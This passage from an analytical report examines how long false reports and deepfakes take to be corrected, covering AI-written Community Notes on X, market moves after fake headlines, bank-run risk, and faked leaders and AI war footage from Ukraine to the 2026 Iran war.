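These figures leave out the notes that never got a verdict. At the time of the download, 71.5% of the AI notes and 79.5% of the human notes were still marked "needs more ratings". Some had too few ratings, and others had support from only one side. The shortage of raters therefore mainly keeps notes from appearing, and does much less to slow verdicts on those that do. Purnell also measures time from when a note is submitted, so the figures would miss any time that an AI saved by writing sooner.

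Early on, AI programs didn't write notes sooner than people did. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, ran their own AI writer on X from November 2025 to January 2026 and compared its 1,614 notes with human notes on the same posts. Contributors who had rated every note on a post scored the AI's notes higher. But X gave AI writers a post only after enough users had flagged it, and where both kinds of writer covered a post, 66% of the human notes came before the AI's. The AI notes received a median of 22 ratings and the human notes 51, and X showed 13% of the AI notes and 18% of the human ones. X's discount for notes with few ratings would produce this result, because a late note can lose to a worse one that was written earlier.

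By June 2026, X was letting AI writers with a good record see posts after a single sign of doubt from a user, such as someone asking X's chatbot whether the post was true. Miller and colleagues report that X's own AI writer submitted the first note on 60% of the posts that it and at least one other writer covered, and wrote 52% of all the notes that X displayed. The 60% is slightly inflated because it excludes notes that the program deleted after poor early ratings. Between the launch and September 2026, the number of notes displayed each day, from humans and AI together, rose by 86%. Even the first note on a post still has to wait for ratings.

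The full wait, from post to visible note, matters most to someone making a decision. The best clue for 2026 is indirect. Arora and colleagues took claims that had received notes on X in the last week of May and looked for the same claims on Bluesky, a rival network. For 478 Bluesky posts that went up before the X note appeared, the median wait for the note was 0.52 days, or about 12.5 hours. The original X posts had usually waited slightly longer. The sample leaves out claims about images and video, and it leans towards slow notes because they leave more time for copies to appear. Still, it suggests that the typical wait was around half a day, even with AI writing half of the displayed notes. AI writers have greatly increased the number of corrections, but they have probably cut the wait by only a few hours.

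Reusing old notes could save much more time. Another 438 of the matching Bluesky posts appeared after the X note existed, so a system that recognised the claim could have corrected them at once. The program that Arora and colleagues built to do this chose a suitable note 73% of the time, so more than a quarter of its corrections would have been misplaced. X already reuses notes on matching images and videos. This helps with recycled footage, because a clip from an old war may already carry a correction from the last time someone reposted it, but it doesn't help with newly made fakes.

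### Notes under strain

The figures above average over everything on X, including celebrity gossip and cryptocurrency scams. A crisis is harder in several ways.

Crises involve subjects that divide people, and in Purnell's data X displayed a smaller share of Community Notes on such subjects. It displayed 7.1% of human-written notes on war and conflict and 5.7% of those on politics, compared with 8.9% of all human-written notes. The shares for AI-written notes were higher, at 13.2% and 15.8%, but still below the 18.0% for AI-written notes overall. On posts about AI-generated content, Li and Bakker's AI note writer had little or no advantage over humans. Li and Bakker suggest that it lacked the special tools needed to detect such content.

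Wu, Fu and colleagues found that flagged health posts surged around outbreaks, vaccine decisions and other major news. They did not measure whether notes were slower on those days, but notes probably were, unless the number of volunteers rose in proportion.

Even a note that appears in time may not stay up. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs, 2026) tracked 43,782 displayed notes, mostly from 2023 and early 2024, and found that 30.2% later lost their helpful status and disappeared. Once a note was visible, many more people rated it. Those who usually agreed with its writer rated it higher and those who usually disagreed rated it lower, which could undo the consensus that had got it displayed. Notes on politics, on health and on posts by influential accounts were more likely to disappear. A correction to a false claim about a disputed massacre might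 therefore appear at noon and be gone by evening, and a study that measured only the time to first appearance would miss its removal.

The fastest signal that a post on X may be misleading is an ordinary reply. *Fact-Checking Comments Precede Community Notes to Misleading Posts on X* covers 1,841 misleading posts and reports that the first comment disputing the post with a reason or evidence came after a median of six minutes. The first Community Note came after 9.7 hours. But the software that identified these comments looked for attempts to correct a post, whether or not the correction was right, and many people also dismissed genuine footage from Tehran as fake. An institution could treat a burst of such comments as a good reason to start checking a post, but not as proof that it is false.

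### Measuring the delay in one institution

An institution can measure its own verification delay by logging when the item first appeared, when someone inside first raised the alarm, when staff reached a finding, when the institution announced it, and when the announcement reached decision-makers. It should also record when someone first took an action that was hard to undo.

Suppose a fake video appears to show a water company announcing that a city's tap water is contaminated. The times in this example are invented.

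| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 09:12 | The video first appears |
| 10:05 | An employee alerts the duty manager |
| 10:50 | Staff confirm that the water is safe and the video is fake |
| 11:00 | A head teacher closes her school and sends the pupils home |
| 11:40 | The company publishes a denial |
| 14:10 | The denial has reached half of the city's head teachers |

The decision time D is 1 hour 48 minutes. The verification delay V, which runs until the public finding, is 2 hours 28 minutes, and the correction reach time C is another 2 hours 30 minutes. V + C is almost five hours, much longer than D, so the fake could have changed the decision before the correction reached people.

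The company might well have thought that it did better. If it had measured only from the alert to the finding, it would have recorded 45 minutes. But 53 minutes had passed before anyone inside noticed the video, and after the finding the company spent another 50 approving a statement. A text message to every school at 10:50, when the company had ten minutes left, would have been an easier remedy than quicker tests and would probably have been enough.

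The first entry is the hardest to get right because nobody is watching when a fake first appears, so someone has to search for the earliest copy afterwards. An institution that skips this search will underestimate V. Wack and colleagues checked by hand that the earliest post in each set was about the rumour.

One incident says little about the next, so the company needs a series. Suppose that it has settled 11 incidents, with these values of V in hours:

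0.8, 1.1, 1.5, 1.9, 2.2, 2.5, 3.0, 4.1, 6.0, 19, 70

The average is 10.2 hours, but nine of the 11 incidents took less time than that, and the other two took 19 and 70 hours. The median of 2.5 hours is a fair estimate for an ordinary case. The company should also look closely at the two slow cases, since a decision is most likely to come before verification finishes in cases like these. It should be careful when adding up the stages of a delay, because the median of the whole is not generally the sum of the medians of its parts. Wu, Fu and colleagues give a total median of 17.6 hours for health notes, which is exactly the sum of the two stage medians, 10.4 and 7.2, so the true figure may be somewhat different.

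Suppose there were four more incidents in which the company never established the truth. They have no V, so they drop out of the calculation, and the record looks better than it should. If the company counts them as longer than any settled case, the median of all 15 rises to 4.1 hours. The most useful figure is usually the share of all suspect items settled before the deadline. If head teachers typically decide within two hours, the company settled four of the 15 cases in time, or 27%. Leaving out the unsettled incidents would have given 36%. Both percentages are too high because they ignore C.

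The published studies have the same problem. Fact-checkers' median of four days applies only to the 63 of 135 rumours (47%) that they checked. About a quarter of all the rumours were checked within four days, and because fewer than half were checked at all, the median wait across all of them is infinite. On X, the 15.3-hour median covers only posts that eventually got a visible note. These were about 10% of the posts with a proposed note, based on counts from Razuvayevskaya and colleagues, though many of the others may not have needed one. Posts that nobody flagged don't appear in the data.

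The missing cases also tend to be the ones that are harder to verify. Items that staff can compare with an original or settle with a phone call are resolved quickly and recorded, while items from places no one can reach stay open and drop out of the record. A crisis produces more of these unreachable items, so delays measured in quiet times are likely to be too short for a crisis. An institution can reduce this bias by opening an entry for every suspect item when it first hears of it, and by waiting until recent cases have had time to be resolved before calculating the latest figures.

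It should also log items that turn out to be genuine. If the contamination had been real and the company had taken three hours to confirm it, people would have kept drinking the water in the meantime.

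## Markets and banks: decisions taken in minutes

Traders can sell shares within seconds of seeing a headline, so even a quick denial usually comes after the first trades. A Community Note on X typically takes about half a day to appear. Reporters have reconstructed four cases minute by minute. Only one, a picture of an explosion near the Pentagon, involved synthetic media. The others were a message from a hacked account, a distorted quotation and a video with the wrong caption.

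### Four false reports

On 23 April 2013 hackers took over the Associated Press (AP) Twitter account and falsely posted that explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. Gandel (2013), in *Tweet Retreat*, timed the post at 1:07:50 p.m. High-frequency traders, who use computers to trade in fractions of a second, first reacted 15 seconds later. Twitter users retweeted the post about 4,000 times in under a minute, according to *Opinion Dynamics and Price Formation* (2014). The Dow Jones Industrial Average fell 0.98% in about three minutes. The AP announced the hack at 1:12, and prices had roughly recovered by about 1:13, according to Associated Press (2013).

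Estimates of the value the S&P 500 briefly lost range from $121 billion to $136.5 billion. The higher figure is better documented, because International Business Times reports how Reuters calculated it: 0.93% of an index worth about $14.6 trillion. The US Department of Justice later charged members of the Syrian Electronic Army, a hacker group that supported President Assad, over a conspiracy that included the false tweet.

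Ten years later, on 22 May 2023, a fake picture of an explosion at the Pentagon spread online. It first appeared on a Facebook account that also posted about the QAnon conspiracy theory, according to the Los Angeles Times' *How a fake AI photo of a Pentagon blast went viral* (2023). At 10:06 a.m. it reached a large audience of traders through Walter Bloomberg, an anonymous Twitter account that reposts market headlines and has no connection with Bloomberg News. The S&P 500 fell 0.26% in three minutes and had recovered by 10:11, according to DP Tribune. The fire service in Arlington, where the Pentagon stands, denied the explosion at 10:27, about a quarter of an hour after the recovery.

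So the official denial can't have caused the recovery. Other people had already spotted problems with the picture. Nick Waters of Bellingcat, an open-source investigation group, pointed out that a fence melted into the crowd barriers and that nobody else was posting images or eyewitness accounts. Hany Farid, a specialist in image forensics, said in *Fake Image of Pentagon Explosion Briefly Sends Jitters Through Stock Market* (Marcelo, 2023) that the windows didn't match photographs of the real building. A viral post preserved by the AI Incident Database (2023) claimed that the index fell 30 points and that the market swing was worth $500 billion. The index stood near 4,190, so a 0.3% dip was about 12 points, worth closer to $100 billion.

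By 7 April 2025 share prices had been falling for days because President Trump had announced tariffs on imports from most of the world. At about 8:30 a.m. a Fox News host asked Kevin Hassett, one of Trump's economic advisers, whether the president would consider a 90-day pause. Hassett answered that the president would decide what he was going to decide. Czopek (2025), in *Trump official didn’t confirm a tariff pause, but markets rallied*, traced what followed:

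| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:09 | Share prices start to climb |
| 10:11 | Hammer Capital, an X account with about 700 followers, posts that Trump is considering a pause for every country except China |
| 10:13 | Walter Bloomberg, by now with 850,000 followers, repeats the claim |
| 10:14 | ForexLive, a market news site, warns that nobody knows where the headline came from |
| Soon after | The television channel CNBC shows the claim in an on-screen banner, and Reuters publishes a story citing CNBC |
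| 10:33 | A CNBC reporter relays a White House denial |
| 10:38 | The White House denies the claim on X |

The market moved by $2.4 trillion between 10:08 and 10:18, according to Dow Jones Market Data figures quoted in Michigan Public's *How a false X post about pausing tariffs*. Share prices fell again after the denial, and the S&P 500 closed 0.2% down. Axios' *Markets lurch on false Trump tariff pause report* describes an 8% swing, measured from the morning's low to its high. Most shares were 2% to 4% down just before the headline, so the headline probably accounts for five to seven points of the rise. Two days later Trump announced a 90-day tariff pause for every country except China, and anyone who had bought at the false peak and held on was then in profit.

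The last case dates from March 2026, when the United States and Israel were at war with Iran and only about 8% of the usual oil was getting through the Strait of Hormuz. On 10 March, at about 1:02 p.m. according to Al Jazeera's *White House denies US military escorted tanker in Hormuz after deleted post*, the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, posted on X that the Navy had escorted a tanker through the strait. Traders took this as a sign that supplies would recover, and the oil price fell. Wright deleted the post after roughly ten minutes, according to a Wall Street Journal account carried by Newswav, or within about half an hour, according to Al Jazeera. The shorter time fits better with other reports that the post was gone within minutes. The White House had denied the escort by 3:01 p.m. at the latest. Wright's department blamed an "incorrectly captioned" video clip, so this was in effect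 recycled footage, apparently posted by mistake.

Roytburg (2026), in *The fog of war is coming from inside the White House*, reports that West Texas Intermediate, the main US grade of crude, fell as much as 19%. Oil was already falling before the post, according to Bloomberg's *US Didn’t Escort Tanker Through Hormuz, Refuting Wright Post* (2026), so the post did not cause all of that drop. At 1:40 p.m. the price was about $81, or 14% below Monday's close, according to Argus Media's *Hormuz escort claim pushes oil futures lower* (2026), which puts Monday's close near $94. If the 19% is also measured from that close, the low was about $76, and the price recovered roughly $5 after the post was deleted. The post may therefore have moved the price by about 6%, though other war news was moving it in the same hour. Roytburg's headline figure of $84 million is the fall in the value of one oil fund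 in ten minutes, not the loss across the market.

### Calm and frightened traders

| Case | Traders' mood beforehand | Approximate move | From wide circulation to denial | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP account, 2013 | Calm, with shares near record highs | Shares down 1% | 4 minutes | Complete within about 5 minutes |
| Pentagon image, 2023 | Fairly calm | Shares down 0.3% | 21 minutes | Complete within about 5 minutes |
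| Tariff headline, 2025 | Frightened | Shares up 5–7% | 22 minutes | Shares gave up the gain |
| Hormuz post, 2026 | Frightened | Oil down about 6% | Up to 2 hours, but deleted much sooner | Partial |

The moves were small when traders were calm and large when they were frightened, as expected from the plausibility argument. An attack on the Pentagon was very unlikely in May 2023, but in April 2025 traders had reason to expect a retreat on tariffs. Axios noted that in Trump's first term they had relied on him to reverse policies that upset the markets. Two days after the false report, he did announce a retreat.

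The two calm cases suggest that the source matters too. Both were about explosions at famous government buildings, but shares fell about three times as far in 2013. *Opinion Dynamics and Price Formation* argues that investors trusted the AP's reputation and verified check mark enough to act without checking. By 2023 anyone could buy a check mark. An account impersonating Bloomberg News had one when it shared the Pentagon picture, according to Michigan Public's *Fake viral images of an explosion at the Pentagon* (2023). The false 2013 tweet was also worse news because it reported that the president was injured.

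The largest of the three share-price moves, however, followed a claim from a weak source. The anonymous account Walter Bloomberg helped to spread both the Pentagon picture and the tariff headline, and the headline moved prices around twenty times as far. CNBC and Reuters repeated only the headline. They may well have kept the rally going, but they can't have started it, because prices were already climbing before CNBC mentioned the claim.

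The difference in content is harder to dismiss. A tariff changes the profits of thousands of companies, while an explosion outside one building would barely affect most of them, even if it were real. Pat O'Hare, a market analyst quoted in Deccan Herald, thought the 2023 dip was small for such alarming news. A false report can move a price a long way if it directly concerns something the price depends on. In September 2008 an old article about the 2002 bankruptcy of United Airlines' parent company resurfaced, and readers took it for a new bankruptcy. The shares lost up to 76% within minutes. Investors were frightened then too, and an airline that had already gone bankrupt once could easily do so again, so the case doesn't show how much of the fall was due to the report's content and how much to its plausibility.

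Whether false news is good or bad also matters. The two large moves followed false good news, which eased a fear already built into prices. Some traders had bet on further bad news and had to reverse their bets quickly. Hammer Capital's post predicted the "mother of all squeezes", a rush to buy back shares by people who had bet on a fall. The same false news would have forced fewer people to trade in a calm week.

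Frightened traders also react more strongly to true reports. The S&P 500 had fallen by almost 5% and then 6% on the two trading days before the tariff headline. The day before Wright's post, a genuine remark by Trump that the war was nearly over helped to cut the price of oil by almost $34 a barrel within hours. The large percentage moves of 2025 and 2026 therefore partly reflect how sensitive prices were to any news. Four cases can't show how much of the difference comes from plausibility. Prices also moved in all four, and nobody has collected the false headlines that traders ignored. On this evidence, the mood of the market probably matters a great deal, through forced trades and higher stakes as well as through belief.

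### Why traders don't wait

Part of the reason is automation. Even in 2013, news companies sold articles that trading programs could score as good or bad, and software could include tweets as well. Whether a person or a program sold first after the AP hoax is still in dispute. Rogow (2013), in *Hoax Shows Growth in Algorithmic Trading*, blames a simple program that searched trusted accounts for combinations such as "explosion" and "White House". Eric Hunsader, whose firm Nanex analyses market data, told Gandel that people probably sold first, because a program would have reacted in milliseconds rather than 15 seconds. Hunsader has the better evidence because he relies on timings, while Rogow relies on the opinions of programmers and traders. But a program that waited for a certain number of retweets could also have taken 15 seconds.

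In both accounts, programs that simply follow price movements then joined the selling. Hunsader found that a fifth of trading volume disappeared in 20 seconds. When buyers withdraw like that, each further sale pushes the price down more.

Other firms avoided the crash altogether. Rogow describes programs that compared the tweet with dozens of other signals, including where related tweets came from and whether other verified accounts had reported the story. The programs found no confirmation and cancelled their trades automatically, well within the decision time and long before the AP's statement. This method suits a public event like an explosion in central Washington, but it would have been less useful for the tariff headline, which only a few people in the White House could confirm or deny.

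Journalists also shorten the decision time by making one claim look like several. Suppose a trader gives a headline a 1 in 10 chance of being true, and thinks a careful outlet is three times as likely to report the story if it is true than if it is false. One report raises her belief to 25%. If she treats X, CNBC and Reuters as three independent reports, she reaches 75%, though all three are repeating one headline of unknown origin. On the day, a CNBC presenter said the channel would try to find the source, but the channel showed the banner anyway. Careful outlets made the same mistake in 2026. Bloomberg at first reported the tanker escort as fact, according to Mediaite's *Trump Energy Secretary Deletes Post Claiming Navy Escorted Oil Tanker*. It was relying on a cabinet secretary's own account, which is normally a good source.

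Prices can also seem to confirm a headline. Czopek reports that the owner of the Walter Bloomberg account told the Wall Street Journal the claim had seemed credible "given the market movement". But prices were rising because other traders had seen the same claim. As in a bank run, people who doubt the story may still act on it if they expect others to, and each purchase makes the headline seem more credible to the next person.

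### Who loses when prices recover

The $136.5 billion loss in 2013 was mostly on paper. Someone who owned shares at 1:07 and still owned them at 1:13 lost nothing. People who sold in between had real losses, and the people who bought from them made matching gains. A pension fund that sold 10,000 shares at $99 and bought them back at $100 would have lost $10,000.

Investors who sell slowly or automatically are the most likely to lose money. Mutual funds fill large orders gradually, so they are usually trading when a false report breaks, and Hunsader thinks high-speed firms gained at their expense. He described the damage as "a lot of paper cuts". Small investors who have told their broker to sell if a share falls to a set price can lose in the same way, even if they never see the fake. In 2025 the losers were people who bought during the rally and sold after the denial. A forger who traded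 in advance would profit, as Joseph Howard did with gold in 1864. Fortune (2023) noted that the Pentagon dip lasted long enough for this, but there is no evidence that anybody planned to profit from it.

Prices don't always recover fully. Shares in United's parent ended that day in 2008 about 11% down, even though it was clear by then that the article was old.

### Bank runs

A share price can recover quickly from a false report because the company itself hasn't changed. But a run can ruin a sound bank, as in Diamond's model, and denying the report later does not undo the damage.

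In the March 2023 run on Silicon Valley Bank, depositors withdrew $42 billion in 24 hours, according to a Reuters report in Cyprus Mail (2025). That was about a quarter of the bank's deposits, and regulators closed the bank the next day. Withdrawals averaged $29 million a minute. At that rate, the bank would have lost about $600 million in the 21 minutes that Arlington's fire service took to deny the explosion.

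That run started without a fake. The bank had just disclosed a large loss, and most of its deposits were above the insured limit, so depositors had good reason to withdraw their money. They also discussed their plans on Twitter. *Narrative Integrity Risk* (Beall, Blask and Reynolds, 2026) cites a 2024 analysis by the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the financial system for the G20 countries. The analysis found that share prices fell more steeply at banks that were discussed more on social media before the runs. Beall, Blask and Reynolds treat this as confirmation that manipulation drove withdrawals, but the finding is about how much people discussed the banks, and people naturally talk more about a bank in trouble. Two of them work for QuietWire, a company that sells systems in this field.

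The only direct attempt to measure what AI-generated rumours might do to a bank is a British study from February 2025, by the research company Say No to Disinfo and the communications firm Fenimore Harper. They used AI to make false headlines, websites and social media posts with the message that customers' money was not safe, then showed such material to 500 people in the UK. Tech Monitor reports that 33.6% said they were extremely likely to move their money and 27.2% somewhat likely. About 80% said they would probably share the material, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Study suggests AI-generated ‘fake news’ could harm banks* (2025).

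From these answers, the study projected that 1,000 advertisements would lead at least 405 people to withdraw. At an average balance of £8,267, the withdrawals would total about £3.3 million, or £10.7 million with sharing. News reports cited the estimate that £10 of advertising could move up to £1 million.

These are stated intentions, and nobody moved any money. Moving an account takes more trouble than saying "extremely likely" in a survey, and customers have less reason to do it when deposit insurance fully covers a balance of £8,267. Respondents had also just read the material with some care, while most people scroll past an advertisement. The coverage mentions no comparison group, so it is unclear how many of the 500 would have said they might switch banks anyway. If one viewer in a hundred withdrew, instead of 40, the same 1,000 advertisements would move about £83,000. The two firms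 also had an interest in a large number, because they advised banks to pay for real-time monitoring and hire disinformation specialists, which would mean more work for companies like theirs.

The study suggests that many people find such a rumour believable, but whether they would act on it is unknown. Woody Malouf, head of financial crime at the fintech company Revolut, called an industry-wide event of this kind unlikely but possible, which seems fair. In November 2024, the Financial Stability Board warned that generative AI could help malicious people cause flash crashes and bank runs.

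There is still no documented bank run that began with synthetic media, and no clear market case like the Pentagon image has emerged in 2026. The closest report is the OECD's *AI-Generated Misinformation Causes Harm to Businesses and Disaster Response in China* (2026), a machine-written summary from July. It lists effects on share prices among the harms of AI-made rumours but does not include company names or the size of the effects, so it is weak evidence.

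Deepfakes have done clearer financial damage in slower frauds. In 2024 criminals used a deepfake video call to persuade an employee of the British engineering firm Arup to transfer more than £20 million. InvestmentNews' *Shareholders accuse Ostin Technology of deepfake-driven $950M pump-and-dump scheme* reports a lawsuit alleging that promoters used deepfake advertisements featuring Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and a Goldman Sachs strategist to push up the share price before selling. The promoters allegedly sent daily buying instructions in WhatsApp groups and removed anyone who objected. Investors had time to check the claims, but the people they asked were part of the alleged fraud. In August 2025 a financial regulator, the FMA, warned about deepfakes that impersonate well-known people to sell investments, and the AI Incident Database links the warning to a similar scheme.

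## War, military command and coups

In a war or a coup, people who act on a fake may kill someone, which no later correction can undo. There is no public record yet of a commander who attacked, surrendered or seized power because synthetic media deceived him. But fakes have appeared in national newspapers during fighting between two nuclear-armed states, and in March 2026 videos of a burning aircraft carrier worried the US president enough that he asked his generals about them.

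| Item | Who might have acted on it | How long they had | When someone refuted it | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zelensky "surrender", March 2022 | Ukrainian soldiers | Hours, for a unit under attack | The same day | No known surrender |
| Marcos "order", April 2024 | Philippine and Chinese forces | No deadline, but minutes in a clash at sea | After three to four days | No known military response |
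| Pakistani "admission", May 2025 | Indian editors and the Indian public | Minutes to hours | Within about a day and a half | Outlets published it, then changed or removed it |
| Burning US carrier, March 2026 | The US president and public | No deadline | For the president, when his generals answered | No known military response |
| Gabon's presidential address, December 2018 | Soldiers and politicians in Gabon | A week, as it turned out | Months later, when specialists found no sign of a fake | A failed coup |

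### Three faked leaders

On 16 March 2022, three weeks into Russia's full-scale invasion, hackers put a deepfake of President Volodymyr Zelensky telling his soldiers to lay down their arms on the website of the television channel Ukraine 24. Reality Defender, a company that sells deepfake detection, says experts have called it the first real attempt to sway a war with a deepfake. The fake was crude, with a head that didn't fit the body and a voice that was too deep. Ukrainian officials had warned two weeks earlier that Russia might release such a video, and this kind of advance warning is called prebunking. Zelensky answered the fake with his own video the day it appeared.

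The defence worked, but the test was easy. A better fake, aimed at a government that wasn't expecting one, might have had more effect. However, soldiers don't normally surrender because of a video on a website. A unit with a working radio can ask its headquarters, and a unit without one has often lost its internet connection too, which makes it less likely to see the fake.

The Philippine government was much slower. In April 2024 a YouTube video combined a cloned voice of President Marcos with still pictures of Chinese and Philippine vessels in the South China Sea. In it, the fake Marcos said he had told soldiers to "retaliate against China if necessary". The order was believable because the two countries' ships had been confronting each other there for months, and an exercise with more than 16,000 Philippine and American personnel was about to start. A mistaken reaction could have drawn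 in the United States, which has a treaty duty to help if someone attacks Philippine vessels in those waters.

Zagrusvon's master's dissertation, *Voice-Cloning as Crisis Threat* (2025), worked out how long the denial took. The original video was gone and five web archives held no copy, so Zagrusvon used vidIQ, a commercial service that tracks YouTube channels, to look up Dapat Balita, the channel that news reports had named as the uploader. The earliest listed video with a title that fitted the fake was dated 20 April in Auckland, where Zagrusvon was working, so the upload fell between 8 p.m. on 19 April and 7:59 p.m. on 20 April in Manila. The president's communications office denied the order on Facebook at 8:31 p.m. on 23 April. The verification delay, V, was therefore between 72 hours 32 minutes and 96 hours 31 minutes.

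Those minutes are less exact than they look. Zagrusvon never saw the video, and the title may have belonged to a different clip. If the fake appeared first on another platform, V was longer. The channel's total view count dropped by 957,551 during the following Auckland day. A mass deletion could explain the drop, which would mean the original had been offline for two days before the denial and only copies were circulating. But YouTube also corrects its counts for other reasons, and Zagrusvon draws no conclusion about the cause. No surviving record shows how many people heard the fake, or whether any Chinese officer did.

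Whatever the exact length of the delay, checking whether the clip was real can have taken very little of it, because Marcos knew what he had ordered. As in the hypothetical water company example, the time was probably spent noticing the fake and agreeing how to respond. The main Philippine news outlets reported the office's denial within hours of its release. Philippine officials suspected foreign involvement, while a deputy speaker of the House thought the clip came from the south of the country.

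The third fake spread while India and Pakistan, both nuclear powers, were exchanging fire. India struck targets in Pakistan on 7 May 2025 in retaliation for an attack that had killed 26 people in Indian-administered Kashmir. The next day, a fabricated video showed Ahmed Sharif Chaudhry, the spokesman for Pakistan's armed forces, admitting the loss of two fighter jets. People usually believe an admission that hurts the speaker, so the fake was well chosen. According to Alt News, an Indian fact-checking site, the channel News18 Bangla broadcast part of the video that day, and *The Times of India*, *The Statesman* and the *Free Press Journal* published articles reporting the admission. *The Times of India* later rewrote its article and the others removed theirs.

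The Indian site BOOM published Chatterjee's fact-check, *Video Of Pakistan Admitting To Losing Two Fighter Jets Is A Deepfake*, at 1:15 p.m. on 9 May. If the video first appeared on 8 May, the fact-check came 13 to 37 hours later. The footage came from a press conference of 27 December 2024, and Alt News found the same journalists sitting in the same order in the same clothes. Only the voice and the lip movements were new. Hany Farid, who had also examined the Pentagon picture, confirmed that the voice was AI-generated. A search for the original footage would have exposed the video in minutes, so the newspapers had time to check it before they published.

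The deepfake was one of many falsehoods. On 9 May the Hindi channel Times Now Navbharat falsely reported that Indian troops had entered Pakistan. Reuters Institute's *Truth is the casualty* describes how the Indian government had meanwhile blocked Pakistani news channels, including the newspaper *Dawn*'s, and ordered X to hide about 8,000 accounts. That probably lengthened the correction reach time, C, because a Pakistani denial had fewer ways to reach Indian viewers. There is no record of either government acting on the deepfake. India's air force had its own evidence of what it had hit, and the two sides stopped fighting on 10 May.

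### The war with Iran

The war that began on 28 February 2026, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran, is the best test so far because there were so many fakes. By 4 March, Shayan Sardarizadeh of BBC Verify thought it might already have produced more viral AI fakes than any earlier conflict, according to the European Broadcasting Union's *AI on the frontlines*.

Counts of the fakes differ widely. *The New York Times* identified more than 110 separate AI-made images and videos in the first two weeks, according to The Decoder's *AI-generated war footage is going viral*. *The AI Propaganda War* (2026), by Cyabra, a company that sells tools for finding disinformation, counted more than 37,000 AI-made or manipulated items in the first week, with 145 million views. Much of the gap probably comes from copies of the same fakes, and Cyabra's definition is also wider.

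A Brookings analysis instead counted the Community Notes on X that mentioned AI. Users had written more than 5,000 since the war started. These made up 7% to 8% of all notes, compared with 1.5% around the 2024 US election. The figures measure how often people suspected AI, not how often anyone used it. Many of the suspicions were wrong, and the search terms included "bot" and "palm" (the name of an old Google model), so some of the notes may not have been about fake pictures.

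#### How much was recycled

The Jerusalem Post reports a study of 592 fact-checks by the Israeli Internet Association from the 12-day war between Israel and Iran in June 2025. In the study, more than 70% of the false content was real material with the wrong date, place or framing, and about a fifth was AI-made.

By March 2026, misleading war footage and images had shifted from old clips towards AI visuals. *How AI Is Reshaping the Future of Warfare*, from the Indian fact-checkers at The Quint, found AI visuals in nearly half of the claims they had checked in the first 26 days of the war on Iran. They also noticed fewer old clips than in the wars in Ukraine and Gaza. *Disinformation about the US–Israel war on Iran* (2026), a monthly brief from the European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO), reports that 34 organisations published 665 fact-checks about the war in March, and 338 fact-checks about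 AI-made content on all subjects. Even if all 338 had concerned the war, they would have made up only 51% of the war fact-checks. Some concerned the Hungarian election, so the true share was lower, and at least half of the war fact-checks dealt with something else, such as recycled footage or a false statement.

AI-made content accounted for 20% of all fact-checks in March, the same share as in January, before the war. AI fakes were evidently common already, and people then began making them about the war. These shares cover only what fact-checkers chose to check, and nobody has measured the share among everything that circulated.

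People still passed off old footage as new. Atkinson (2026), in *AI clips, old footage add to Iran war misinformation*, describes a video said to show an Iranian strike on a port in Dubai that actually showed a ship fire in July 2021. She also found an AI clip of missiles hitting Tel Aviv that its maker had labelled as entertainment. Facebook users reposted it without the label, and one added that the footage had been "verified as genuine". In October, Full Fact's *Compilation video shared of ‘US strikes on Iran’* (2026) identified a compilation that mixed AI fakes with clips from Lebanon and Gaza.

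#### States and people paid for views

Governments published some of the fakes under their own names. Iran's embassy in Austria posted an AI-made picture of a child's bloodstained backpack, and the state-controlled *Tehran Times* shared a fake satellite image of a wrecked American radar in Qatar that drew almost a million views. Israeli Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu's official account posted a video in which he urged Iranians, in Farsi, to overthrow their government. The message was his own, but he doesn't speak Farsi and the voice was AI-generated. German outlets including *Der Spiegel* also published AI-made images that had reached them through an Iranian agency network, according to The Decoder.

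Researchers disagree about how much of the rest came from Iran's government. *Deepfakes on the Front Lines* (2026), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, an American think tank, attributes most of the AI videos to influence networks linked to the Iranian government. In *2026 Iran War False Claims Tracking Center*, Marchl, Rubinson and colleagues (2026) logged 151 false claims for the rating company NewsGuard by late August. Most favoured Iran, but only a handful began in Iranian state media.

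Both could be true, since a state can work through accounts that hide the connection. Tuquero (2026) reports for the fact-checking site PolitiFact that Clemson University researchers found about 60 such accounts linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guards, the force that protects the regime. But an account can favour Iran without being run by it. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *How pro-Iran networks gained a billion views on war propaganda* (2026) traced two networks on X, with 41 accounts in total, using the accounts' locations, name changes and habit of reposting one another. Iranian embassies shared their posts, but the researchers found no other sign of a link to a state.

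Money was another motive. X pays some users according to how many people see their posts, and its head of product said that about 99% of the accounts sharing AI war footage were trying to exploit those payments, though he is a company executive and the underlying data aren't public. UNB, a Bangladeshi news agency, quotes an estimate that X pays $8 to $12 per million views by verified users. ISD's two networks drew about 1.14 billion views in the first month, which would have earned them $9,000 to $14,000, or roughly $220 to $330 per account, if every viewer had been verified. That could still be worthwhile in Yemen or Pakistan, but it is a small sum for so much reach, and it suggests that a government could buy the same reach very cheaply. ISD couldn't tell whether the motive was money or belief.

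#### Real footage that people rejected

Verification became harder during the war. Planet Labs, a satellite company, extended its delay in releasing images of the region from four days to two weeks, according to The Decoder. For a journalist with no other way to see a bombed airfield, verification could therefore hardly take less than two weeks. Governments with their own satellites did not face this delay.

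The worst confusion concerned a real event. American strikes hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, on the first day of the war, according to *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War* (Alimardani and Rigot, 2026). Iranian authorities put the dead at more than 165, mostly children. The embassy's fake backpack was meant to illustrate those deaths, but once people had exposed it as fake, it helped those who denied the deaths. As in Tehran in June 2025, people dismissed genuine pictures as AI-made or old. For hours, Grok, the chatbot built into X, kept misidentifying a real photograph of the wrecked school as one from an attack in Kabul in 2021.

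Members of a parliament deciding whether to support the war would want to know about Minab, and a chatbot might have told some of them that the picture was old.

#### Did anyone in command act on a fake?

In the closest case, videos appeared to show the American aircraft carrier USS *Abraham Lincoln* on fire. Ward reports in *How misinformation and AI deepfakes on social media* that President Trump said he had called his generals to find out if the videos were real. They were not, and on 15 March he posted that nobody had even shot at the ship.

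If his account is right, the fake reached the commander-in-chief and was exposed by the first question he asked. The question was easy to settle because the ship was his own, and its crew or anyone in contact with them could answer. A president who saw a convincing video of Iranian missiles being fuelled would have had to rely on satellites and spies, and his generals might have answered "probably not".

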